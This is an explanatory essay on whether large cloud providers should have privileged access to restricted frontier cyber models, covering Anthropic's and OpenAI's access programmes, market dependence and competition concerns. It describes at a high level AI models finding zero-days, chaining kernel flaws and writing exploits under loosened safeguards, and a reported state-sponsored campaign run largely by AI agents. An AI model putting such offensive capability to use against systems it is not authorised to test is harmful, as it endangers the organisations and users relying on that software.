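# Whether cloud providers should have access to restricted frontier AI models

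## Restricted model access and the roles of a cloud provider

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software services from their own data centres. The largest American ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Banks, hospitals, shops and government departments run much of their software on these services. Since April 2026, the three providers have also been among the few organisations allowed to use certain AI models that the public cannot. The developers that train these models decide who gets access. People disagree about whether cloud providers should have it, partly over computer security and partly over competition and who should make the decision.

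A restricted access arrangement allows only organisations selected by the developer to use a model, either before its general release or instead of a general release. Pre-release access is a narrower term that covers only use before general release, whether for testing or defensive work.

Developers began to restrict models because the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders, who repair them, and attackers, who write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's own developers did not know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another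 was in FFmpeg, a video tool used in many other programs, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering. Such flaws had survived so long in large part because few people have the skill to find them.

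Concerns about the cyber capabilities of AI models predate Mythos. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model* that OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at cyber tasks in February 2026. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, with the AI doing most of the tactical work.

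Developers usually try to prevent misuse with safeguards: training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. These work badly here because a harmful request and a legitimate one can be word for word the same. A tester hired by a bank to break into its servers needs the same code as a thief. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. Limiting who could use the model was a temporary substitute that provided a head start, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

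### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve named participants: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Participants could use it on their own systems and on open-source software, which most commercial products contain. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

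Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Participants could reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. The last three are managed model services, which let a cloud provider's customers use AI models without hosting them. AWS, Google and Microsoft were therefore both participants and delivery channels from the first day.

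On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among them. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said a successful attack on any newcomer's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A large cloud provider fits that description about as well as any company could.

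By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic thought the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Even so, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need tools of this kind. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI security, within hours of the expansion, CyberScoop reported.

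The programme was interrupted in June, when Red Hot Cyber reported that Anthropic had suspended access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic then looked for ways to let more people benefit from the model without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes its approach of putting Mythos 5 inside security products. A customer of such a product gets an output such as a list of suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

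Then, on 6 October, Anthropic folded Glasswing into a larger scheme with open applications, which it describes in *Cyber Verification Program*. The scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
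| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access, the top tier, without having to seek approval again for current models. New applicants to that tier go through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government, and operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them. The early members, including the three cloud providers, therefore keep access that a similar company applying today would have to justify.

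By December 2026 the top model in the programme was Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky cyber and biology work. "Access", which in April meant being able to use the model at all, now mostly means being able to use a public model with fewer safeguards. This weakens any argument based on outsiders having nothing, though the restriction still matters to people whose work the safeguards block.

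### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a more open programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which clearly reads as a criticism of hand-picked lists. But OpenAI also selected users, at first giving GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

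OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as a version scanner. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declines when the user then asks it to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing to defenders of critical infrastructure, builds that attack.

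In August OpenAI reorganised this under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported results from an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue is not meant to serve these offensive-looking requests, so its low score does not measure its value for everyday defence. The results do show that you need to know a participant's tier to judge what its access allows.

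As of late November, OpenAI treats Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber as one programme. Red customers get GPT-5.6 Cyber and, with further approval, the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cited OpenAI's figure of "thousands" of participating security professionals. It also reported some researchers' complaint that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can take a freely downloadable model and remove its guardrails. In December OpenAI announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Amazon Bedrock.

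### Government testing is a separate matter

Government evaluators also get early access to models, separately from the programmes above. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Department of Commerce, early access to new models for national security testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with reduced safeguards.

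CAISI measures what a model can do. It does not repair software, and submitting a model for testing does not give a developer the right to use another developer's model. Microsoft and Google signed as developers of their own models, so these agreements have no bearing on whether either company should have access to Mythos. The main connection between government testing and restricted access is that the US government takes part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's top tier.

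Government testing of AI models has become less transparent. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability in August. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not published the details. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and cited sources who said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders therefore cannot rely on a public government assessment to judge how dangerous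 a restricted model is.

### Four roles, often in one company

"Should cloud providers have access?" sounds like one question, but a provider can stand in four different relations to a restricted model.

As a defender, a cloud provider uses the model to secure its own code and data centres. Access in this role means little more than that some of its engineers may use the model. Anthropic's approval covers internal work by default. To use the model for customers' security work, a company must apply again for each service, and customers may not prompt the model themselves in any service Anthropic has so far opened to applications. OpenAI likewise forbids Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into customer products, though it has a separate partner programme for security companies. If AWS has access as a defender, it may search its own storage software for flaws, but that access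 does not by itself allow it to search a customer's website.

A host runs the model in its data centres so that other organisations can call it. A provider included as a host sits between the developer and the user, whether or not its own staff may use the model. The developer then depends on what the host's service can do. For example, Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety alerts by default. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support that, so only customers with special data arrangements can use the programme there.

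Selling is a commercial role that usually goes with hosting. The provider brings in customers and bills them, but it need not decide who gets access. An organisation that comes to Anthropic's programme through a cloud account still proves its identity in Anthropic's own portal, and Anthropic decides whether to grant access. Selling can still be valuable to the provider. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, announced the model to Google Cloud customers on the day Glasswing launched, as a private preview for a select group, and presented it as part of Google's commitment to offer models from the leading laboratories. AWS benefits similarly from OpenAI, which is funding up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services to spend on Daybreak models, with $50,000 for each eligible customer.

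The last role is investor or rival, which gives the provider an interest in the developer's success or failure. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. All three also sell products that compete with the developers' own. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive in April, and CX Today described Microsoft's new MAI models as a move to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini models appear in Anthropic's own comparison table for Fable 5.2, where one of them wins on a test of business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. AWS's Continuum checks which flaws in a customer's code an attacker could exploit and proposes patches, so it overlaps with the scanning tools that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Investment and rivalry give a provider no access by themselves, but they affect how far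 anyone should trust it in the other three roles.

| Role | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Glasswing launch participant | Glasswing launch participant | Glasswing launch participant |
| Host and seller | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI, now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Microsoft Foundry |
| Investor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Rival | Continuum | Gemini | MAI |

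An argument that succeeds for one role can fail for another. Someone could, without contradiction, want Google's engineers to scan Google's servers with Mythos but doubt that Google should host a competitor's model. Someone could also be content with the hosting but object to Google's engineers getting the model months before those at a smaller cloud company.

### Shared responsibility

When a cloud provider repairs its own systems, how much a customer gains depends on where the flaw is. Cloud contracts are based on shared responsibility, under which the provider secures the layers it runs and the customer secures what it puts on them.

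Suppose a hospital rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the provider's hardware, and installs Linux and an appointment-booking program on it. Someone then discovers a flaw in the Linux kernel like the one Mythos Preview found. If the provider's underlying machines use that kernel, the provider must repair them, and the hospital benefits without doing anything. But the hospital's copy of Linux has the same flaw, and the hospital's staff must install that update themselves. The hospital is also responsible for mistakes in the booking program and for weak administrator passwords. This division of responsibility depends on the service. If the hospital had rented a finished booking system from the provider, the provider would be responsible for far more of this.

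The same division holds when the customer itself has access to a restricted model. JPMorganChase uses OpenAI's cyber models on Amazon Bedrock to run test attacks on itself, and the bank's security team then decides what to change.

Supporters of including cloud providers argue that so many organisations depend on the same few platforms that fixing flaws there early protects more people than doing so almost anywhere else. Opponents of privileged access for the largest providers answer that it gives a head start to companies that are already dominant and have their own stakes in the AI market, while smaller defenders wait. A third group favours conditional access, decided separately for each role, so that a provider allowed to scan its own systems would not automatically be allowed to host the model, sell it or learn from it as a competitor.

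## The case for including cloud providers

In its strongest form, the argument for giving cloud providers early access has four steps:

1. Governments and essential services run on a few cloud platforms.
2. A flaw in a layer that customers share exposes all of them.
3. Only the provider can examine and repair that layer.
4. So the provider should have the best tools for finding flaws before attackers do.

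Anthropic and the providers give similar reasons. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that partners would work on systems that represent "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", or roughly, software through which one attack could reach many victims. AWS said in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it and Anthropic were putting "internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers" first because hundreds of millions of people use these groups' software and services. In *From capability to responsibility* (2026), Microsoft called Glasswing a practical example of phased release, in which trusted defenders try a model in constrained settings before others get it. Google Cloud's announcement was more promotional.

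All of these companies stand to earn money from the programme, so each step of the argument needs outside evidence. Even if every step holds, the argument supports access for a provider only as a defender, not as a host or seller.

### How much runs on a few platforms

Synergy Research Group put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61%, down from the 63% that TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* reported for a year earlier.

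These shares are a poor measure of what hospitals and banks depend on. About a third of the market now consists of AI services, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's top ten. When a start-up rents chips to train a chatbot, the provider's share rises without any hospital becoming more dependent on it. Much computing also happens outside the cloud. Roy Illsley of the research firm Omdia estimated that cloud services ran 36% of all workloads in 2025 and that organisations ran another 36% on their own premises, according to figures published by TechTarget. If the big three's share of cloud workloads matched their 63% share of spending, they would run a little under a quarter of all workloads. That is only a rough guess, but it is clearly an exaggeration to say that everything runs on three clouds.

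The evidence is stronger for particular governments and industries. Since 2011, AWS has run GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for US government work, operated by US citizens on US soil. AWS says GovCloud meets Class D of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, and the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data. AWS has also committed up to $50 billion to AI and high-performance computing for the government. Approvals allow agencies to put sensitive work on a platform, but they aren't evidence of how much work agencies put there.

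Defence contracts are a closer measure of use. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion, and DefenseScoop later reported that orders had passed $3 billion. The Department of the Navy has placed orders with all four. In September 2026 the Pentagon opened bidding for a ten-year successor worth up to $21.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Only US-based "hyperscale" providers, those with the largest data centre networks, can bid for this core contract. A separate contract for smaller providers should follow around spring 2027. The Pentagon therefore wants more suppliers but still expects to build on the largest ones.

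The same four providers were among eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The others were SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Reflection. Anthropic was not among the eight. DefenseScoop (2026) linked the deals to an earlier contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over ethical limits on using AI in warfare and surveillance. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, said more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months.

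These agreements cover only what the eight companies supply to the military, and they give no company a right to use another developer's restricted model. They do show that the military is placing more of its most sensitive work with these providers. They also add to the case for access, because if AWS uses Mythos to repair code that its government data centres also run, the Pentagon benefits even though Anthropic is not one of the eight.

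Financial regulators have produced the best evidence of dependence on cloud providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three European regulators name technology suppliers as critical to finance and supervise them directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). The regulators collected the registers in which banks, insurers and other financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Suppliers could object before the final decision. This is much better evidence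 than market share, because the regulators worked from real contracts and considered whether customers had alternatives.

The UK has made similar designations. In *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, HM Treasury named the British or European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties" from 13 July 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can now gather information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules on them. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

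Both regimes have limits. British oversight covers only a company's systemic services to the financial sector, and financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the DORA list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

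So the claim of dependence is well supported for European finance and American defence. It is plausible for hospitals, water companies and power grids, but these figures don't show which of their systems would stop, or leak data, if a given platform failed.

US policy divides critical infrastructure into sectors such as energy, water, health care and financial services, but cloud computing falls under information technology and has no sector of its own. A hospital that keeps its records on Azure depends on Azure however the government classifies it. Still, American supporters of access can't rely on a cloud provider's legal status, and have to show who depends on it and for what. The lack of a separate sector may matter little to providers in practice, because operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for Anthropic's top access tier.

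### Whether one flaw exposes every customer

A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. A flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer break out of their virtual machine and read the data of everyone else on the computer. A flaw in the service that checks logins could be worse, since customers across many computers use it. Most flaws are far less serious.

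The FCA warned in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that disruption at one of these providers could affect several firms or markets at the same time. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, as Morrison Foerster noted in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Form3, one of the newly designated British firms, runs its payment services on several clouds at once. This helps if one of them goes down, but it helps much less against an attacker who wants to steal data, because data held on several clouds can leak from any of them.

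Providers also build barriers between customers and between regions. AWS GovCloud has its own isolated infrastructure, so breaking into an ordinary AWS data centre does not automatically give an attacker access to GovCloud. But if both run the same faulty program, the attacker may be able to repeat the attack there. A flaw in a shared layer therefore does not always expose everyone who uses it. The exposure depends on whether the barriers stop the attack and how widely the provider uses the faulty code.

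Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, covered the first annual report by EU regulators on technology failures in finance. Suppliers of all kinds, not only cloud providers, caused about a third of the failures. The figure is not a count of attacks, so it provides little direct evidence about flaws that an AI model could find. A third is still a large share, but a more secure cloud would probably have helped less with the other two-thirds or so, which had other causes.

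We don't know how many serious flaws in shared layers would let an attacker move from one customer to others. Providers are the ones in a position to know, but AWS has said only that Mythos Preview found "additional opportunities to strengthen our code", which could mean anything from untidy error handling to a vulnerability in the hypervisor.

### Whether only the provider can find and repair the flaw

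The part of this claim about repair is easier to support. Only AWS can install a new hypervisor on its machines, however skilled its customers are, so AWS must install the fix even if someone else finds the flaw.

Cloud platforms contain a lot of open-source software, whose code anyone can search for flaws. Anthropic found the Linux kernel flaws itself and reported them to the kernel's maintainers, and the Linux Foundation was also a launch participant in Glasswing. For this software, giving a cloud provider access adds another searcher to those already looking.

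A provider's access matters most for its private code. Much of a cloud platform never leaves the provider's data centres, even as finished programs, so outsiders can only send it requests and observe the replies. When outsiders do have a finished program, a capable model can sometimes help them test it without the source code. Anthropic listed this "black box testing of binaries" among the tasks it expected partners to do.

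A provider could instead hand its code to a company that already has the model. Anthropic could run the search, or a security firm such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, both launch participants, could do it under contract. But the provider would then have to show another company some of its most sensitive code, and its own engineers would still need to confirm each finding and write the fix. Giving the provider access is therefore the most practical way to search this code, though not the only one.

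### Whether access gives a head start over attackers

A head start is useful if the provider fixes the flaws in its systems before attackers get comparable tools. Anthropic estimated that others would catch up within 6 to 12 months, so there was little time from the start. The evidence on results addresses how quickly participants have fixed the flaws they found.

The providers' case depends on how much the restricted model adds to the tools they already have. In AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale*, Amy Herzog, the company's chief information security officer, reports that AWS ran Mythos Preview on important code that other AI tools were already reviewing continuously, and it still produced new findings. She also reports that it was more productive than earlier models and needed less guidance from engineers. This is the most relevant evidence for the providers' case, because a new tool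 has the least left to find in well-checked code. But AWS was selling the same model to its customers, and Herzog gives neither the number of flaws nor their severity.

The added value probably also differs between providers and over time. Google trains its own Gemini models and could use the strongest of them internally. Since the public can now use the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, a provider denied the restricted version today would lose less than one denied it in April. It would mainly lose the ability to build and run exploits, which engineers use to check that a suspected flaw is real.

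The last step also involves judging whether AWS should get access before a hospital software company, and no measurement can settle this. Even if AWS would use Mythos well, the answer depends on whether places are scarce. If including AWS takes nothing from anyone else, supporters only need to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If Anthropic can review and support only a limited number of organisations, supporters need to show that AWS would do more good with the place than the organisation that has to wait, which is much harder.

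The argument from dependence also applies to more companies than the three that hold the privileged position. Oracle has a place on the Pentagon's cloud contract, an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks and a British designation. It was not among Glasswing's twelve named participants, though it may have been one of the 40 or so others. The Treasury now also considers BlackRock and Bloomberg critical to British finance, and neither is a cloud provider. The argument therefore supports giving access to the companies that others depend on most, whether or not they are cloud providers, though many cloud providers would qualify.

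### Staff and computing power

Supporters also argue that large providers can make better use of the model than most organisations can. Anthropic found that the bottleneck is now verifying and repairing flaws. A company with a few overworked programmers might not know which of 500 reports to look at first. A large provider has security teams who can sort the reports, test the repairs and roll them out without interrupting the service. In *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), Microsoft described security as a race "constrained by human time", and it has more staff time for this work than almost any other organisation.

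AWS says it analyses more than 400 trillion network flows a day and that in 2025 it blocked over 300 million attempts to maliciously encrypt customers' stored files. It also says one of its AI systems cut the time engineers spend analysing security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. These figures describe watching traffic and logs for attacks, which is different work from confirming a flaw in a storage service and rewriting the code without breaking it for millions of customers. The figures do not cover how many people AWS has to fix such flaws or how fast they do it.

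The argument from computing power is weaker. Participants can use Mythos over the internet without their own data centres, and Anthropic's credits helped with the cost during the preview. Having the model read a billion tokens of code would have cost $25,000 at the April price and costs $8,000 at the December price. A thorough search would cost more, because the model reads the same code many times and its output is also billed, but plenty of medium-sized companies could afford it.

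A reasonable reply to the staffing argument is that large providers have been reviewing their code for years, so an hour of the model's time might find more flaws in a payroll program that no security expert has examined. Finding those flaws helps only if someone can repair the program. Access may therefore do the most good where there are both neglected flaws and people to fix them, and it isn't obvious that the largest providers fit that description best. A comparison would require the number of serious flaws that each kind of participant repaired, per engineer or per dollar.

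### Customers too small for selection

Cloud providers may also be able to pass the benefits of access on to customers too small to ever become a developer's partners themselves, such as a dental practice with one rented server. AWS says, "What we learn protecting one customer helps protect all customers."

The most convincing reason to include cloud providers is that they can repair the layers their customers share. Few other companies can protect so many small organisations with a single repair, although under shared responsibility a customer such as a dental practice must still look after its own software.

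Security products could go further by giving small businesses some of the benefits of a restricted model. In the same post, AWS announced that its Security Agent was generally available. The agent looks for flaws in a customer's applications, tries to exploit them to confirm that they are real, and suggests repairs. It works on Azure, Google Cloud and a customer's own machines as well as on AWS. However, AWS did not say that the agent uses Mythos, and using Mythos this way would need separate approval under Anthropic's current rules.

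AWS gave early access to Mythos Preview through Bedrock only to a "select group" of customers on an allow-list. Hosting of this kind makes the model more convenient for organisations that already have permission, but it doesn't extend access to those that don't, such as a dental practice.

Shared knowledge is the least certain of these benefits. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing, and said that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". If AWS finds a common type of mistake in its storage code and publishes it, a small cloud company without Mythos can search for the same mistake. If AWS keeps the finding to itself, only its own customers benefit. Whether access for the largest providers helps people beyond their own customers therefore depends heavily on how much those providers publish, and the terms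 leave that largely up to them.

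## The case against privileged access for the largest providers

Critics object that privileged access favours dominant companies, leaves smaller and foreign providers to face the same attackers without the same help, and lets private companies make a public decision. Few critics make all three objections, and they disagree about what should replace the current system.

### Who objects, and to what

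The competition argument comes mainly from Madhavi Singh in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Shortly after Glasswing began, Singh pointed out that Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser while competitors could not, so their products might be more vulnerable than Google's once the model became public. CrowdStrike would gain the same advantage over smaller security firms. Singh also found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were not included.

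Singh thinks Glasswing might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade, and Singh suggests the partners may violate it by sharing technical information in private and by jointly keeping outsiders away from the model. The second claim looks weak because a company may generally decide on its own whom to supply, and Anthropic appears to have chosen the participants itself. A joint boycott would require AWS or Google to have agreed to keep rivals out, and Singh offers no evidence that they did. The information sharing is a more plausible concern because the partners did agree to it, though sharing details of a Linux flaw is very different from sharing prices.

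Singh's modest remedy is for the companies to ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. The review could limit how long the exclusivity lasts. It could also look at how partners will be kept from using the model to improve the products they sell, which matters a great deal for AWS.

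Even the Linux Foundation, a launch participant in Project Glasswing, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that access to the best security tools should be "evenly distributed and not concentrated in the hands of the few". It still supported the project because open-source maintainers would get the model free. It was worried about who can afford the tools and the staff, not about Anthropic choosing partners.

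In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access. Hurel argues that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one, because it doesn't specify what the partner may do with a model. The label can also be worth money, because it keeps out competitors and helps a company win government contracts. Hurel says this about AI developers that give the US government early access, but it seems to apply at least as well to cloud providers, which compete for some of the same contracts.

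Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, want workers and watchdogs to have a say. These critics would not all welcome the same reform. Singh wants the US government to review the arrangement, while Hurel worries about the government deciding on access in secret, under a classified threshold. Moving the decision from Anthropic to the government would partly satisfy Singh but add to Hurel's worry.

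### From early user to seller

AWS is the clearest example of how a provider can turn access into a commercial advantage. In April it was running Mythos Preview on its own code. In June it began a limited preview of its security product Continuum, which Help Net Security's *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* (2026) describes. Continuum gathers a customer's list of known flaws, scans for more, and ranks them by whether an attacker could reach the affected program and how much damage would follow. It then builds working exploits in an isolated environment to check which flaws are real, and recommends a patch or a change to the network. At first a person reviews everything, but the customer can later let Continuum make more of the repairs itself.

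By December, Continuum was combining Anthropic's Mythos and other models with information about each customer's systems, according to Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026). Within eight months, AWS had gone from using Mythos on its own code to selling a service that uses it. This is close to what Singh wanted a regulator to examine. It isn't necessarily an abuse, since Anthropic's rules allow such uses with separate approval.

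It is also hard to tell how much the early access helped. AWS says it built Continuum on "lessons learned from running security across AWS and Amazon.com", which may or may not include lessons from Glasswing. Engineers who have used a model for two months presumably know which tasks it does well and which waste their time, while a competitor without access would have to guess. But Continuum can switch between models from several developers, so AWS would probably have built something like it anyway, and early access likely gave it a head start of a few months.

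### The December agreement with OpenAI

On 1 December 2026, at AWS's annual conference, AWS and OpenAI announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock through Daybreak Red, OpenAI's higher tier. Bedrock also offers the general models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through Daybreak Blue. A stronger model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, is due soon. AWS also plans to use both Cyber models inside Continuum, according to Clubic's *OpenAI offre jusqu'à 25 millions de dollars aux entreprises*.

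The two companies are also connecting their security products. OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that needs an immediate fix in a public service with access to customer records, but that no attacker could reach in an isolated test environment. Continuum can distinguish the two cases using the customer's network paths and access permissions on AWS. A developer can then bring the finding into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to adapt and test the proposed patch. Engineers from both companies will work inside the AWS environments of customers who want more help.

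Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the goal was to release future cyber models on OpenAI's own service and on Bedrock on the same day, according to ITWeb. This would end any wait for AWS customers, but it would not put them ahead of everyone else. OpenAI's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reproduces, offers eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber through OpenAI's own interface and Codex too. An approved defender therefore does not need AWS to get the model. Other parts of the arrangement are less open:

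| Benefit | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber | Approved defenders, through AWS or directly from OpenAI |
| OpenAI-funded credits | Eligible AWS customers in essential services |
| Flaw ranking based on AWS network and permission data | Continuum customers with systems on AWS |
| Joint teams of AWS and OpenAI engineers | Customers with systems on AWS |
| Amazon's reports of malicious open-source packages | Anyone who uses the OpenSSF database |

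The last row lists the only benefit that reaches defenders who have no relationship with either company. According to Infobae, Amazon has contributed more than 195,000 reports to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) database. This is evidence that AWS shares some of its security work, but nothing links the reports to a restricted model, so they aren't evidence that it shares what it learns from Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

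Suppose two water companies qualify for Daybreak Red, one on AWS and the other with a small regional host. Both can use GPT-6 Cyber. The one on AWS can also get $50,000 of credits and a product that already has data on which of the company's machines an attacker could reach. The other has to pay for its own usage and either supply that data itself or find a different product that can.

The $25 million in credits is a small inducement, since it would cover 500 customers at $50,000 each and expires on 31 March 2027. Continuum's use of AWS data is likely to matter for longer. Some of this advantage comes from good engineering, because a security tool with data on the customer's network should rank flaws better than one without it. Customers would lose something if a regulator forbade this use of data. Critics have a stronger complaint if AWS can get restricted models for such a product and a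 rival security company with an equally good product cannot.

### What competition authorities have found

Such an advantage lasts longer when customers rarely leave. Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Customers who leave must pay to move their data out, and often have to rework software that relies on one provider's features. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Data centres are expensive to build, and larger providers have lower average costs.

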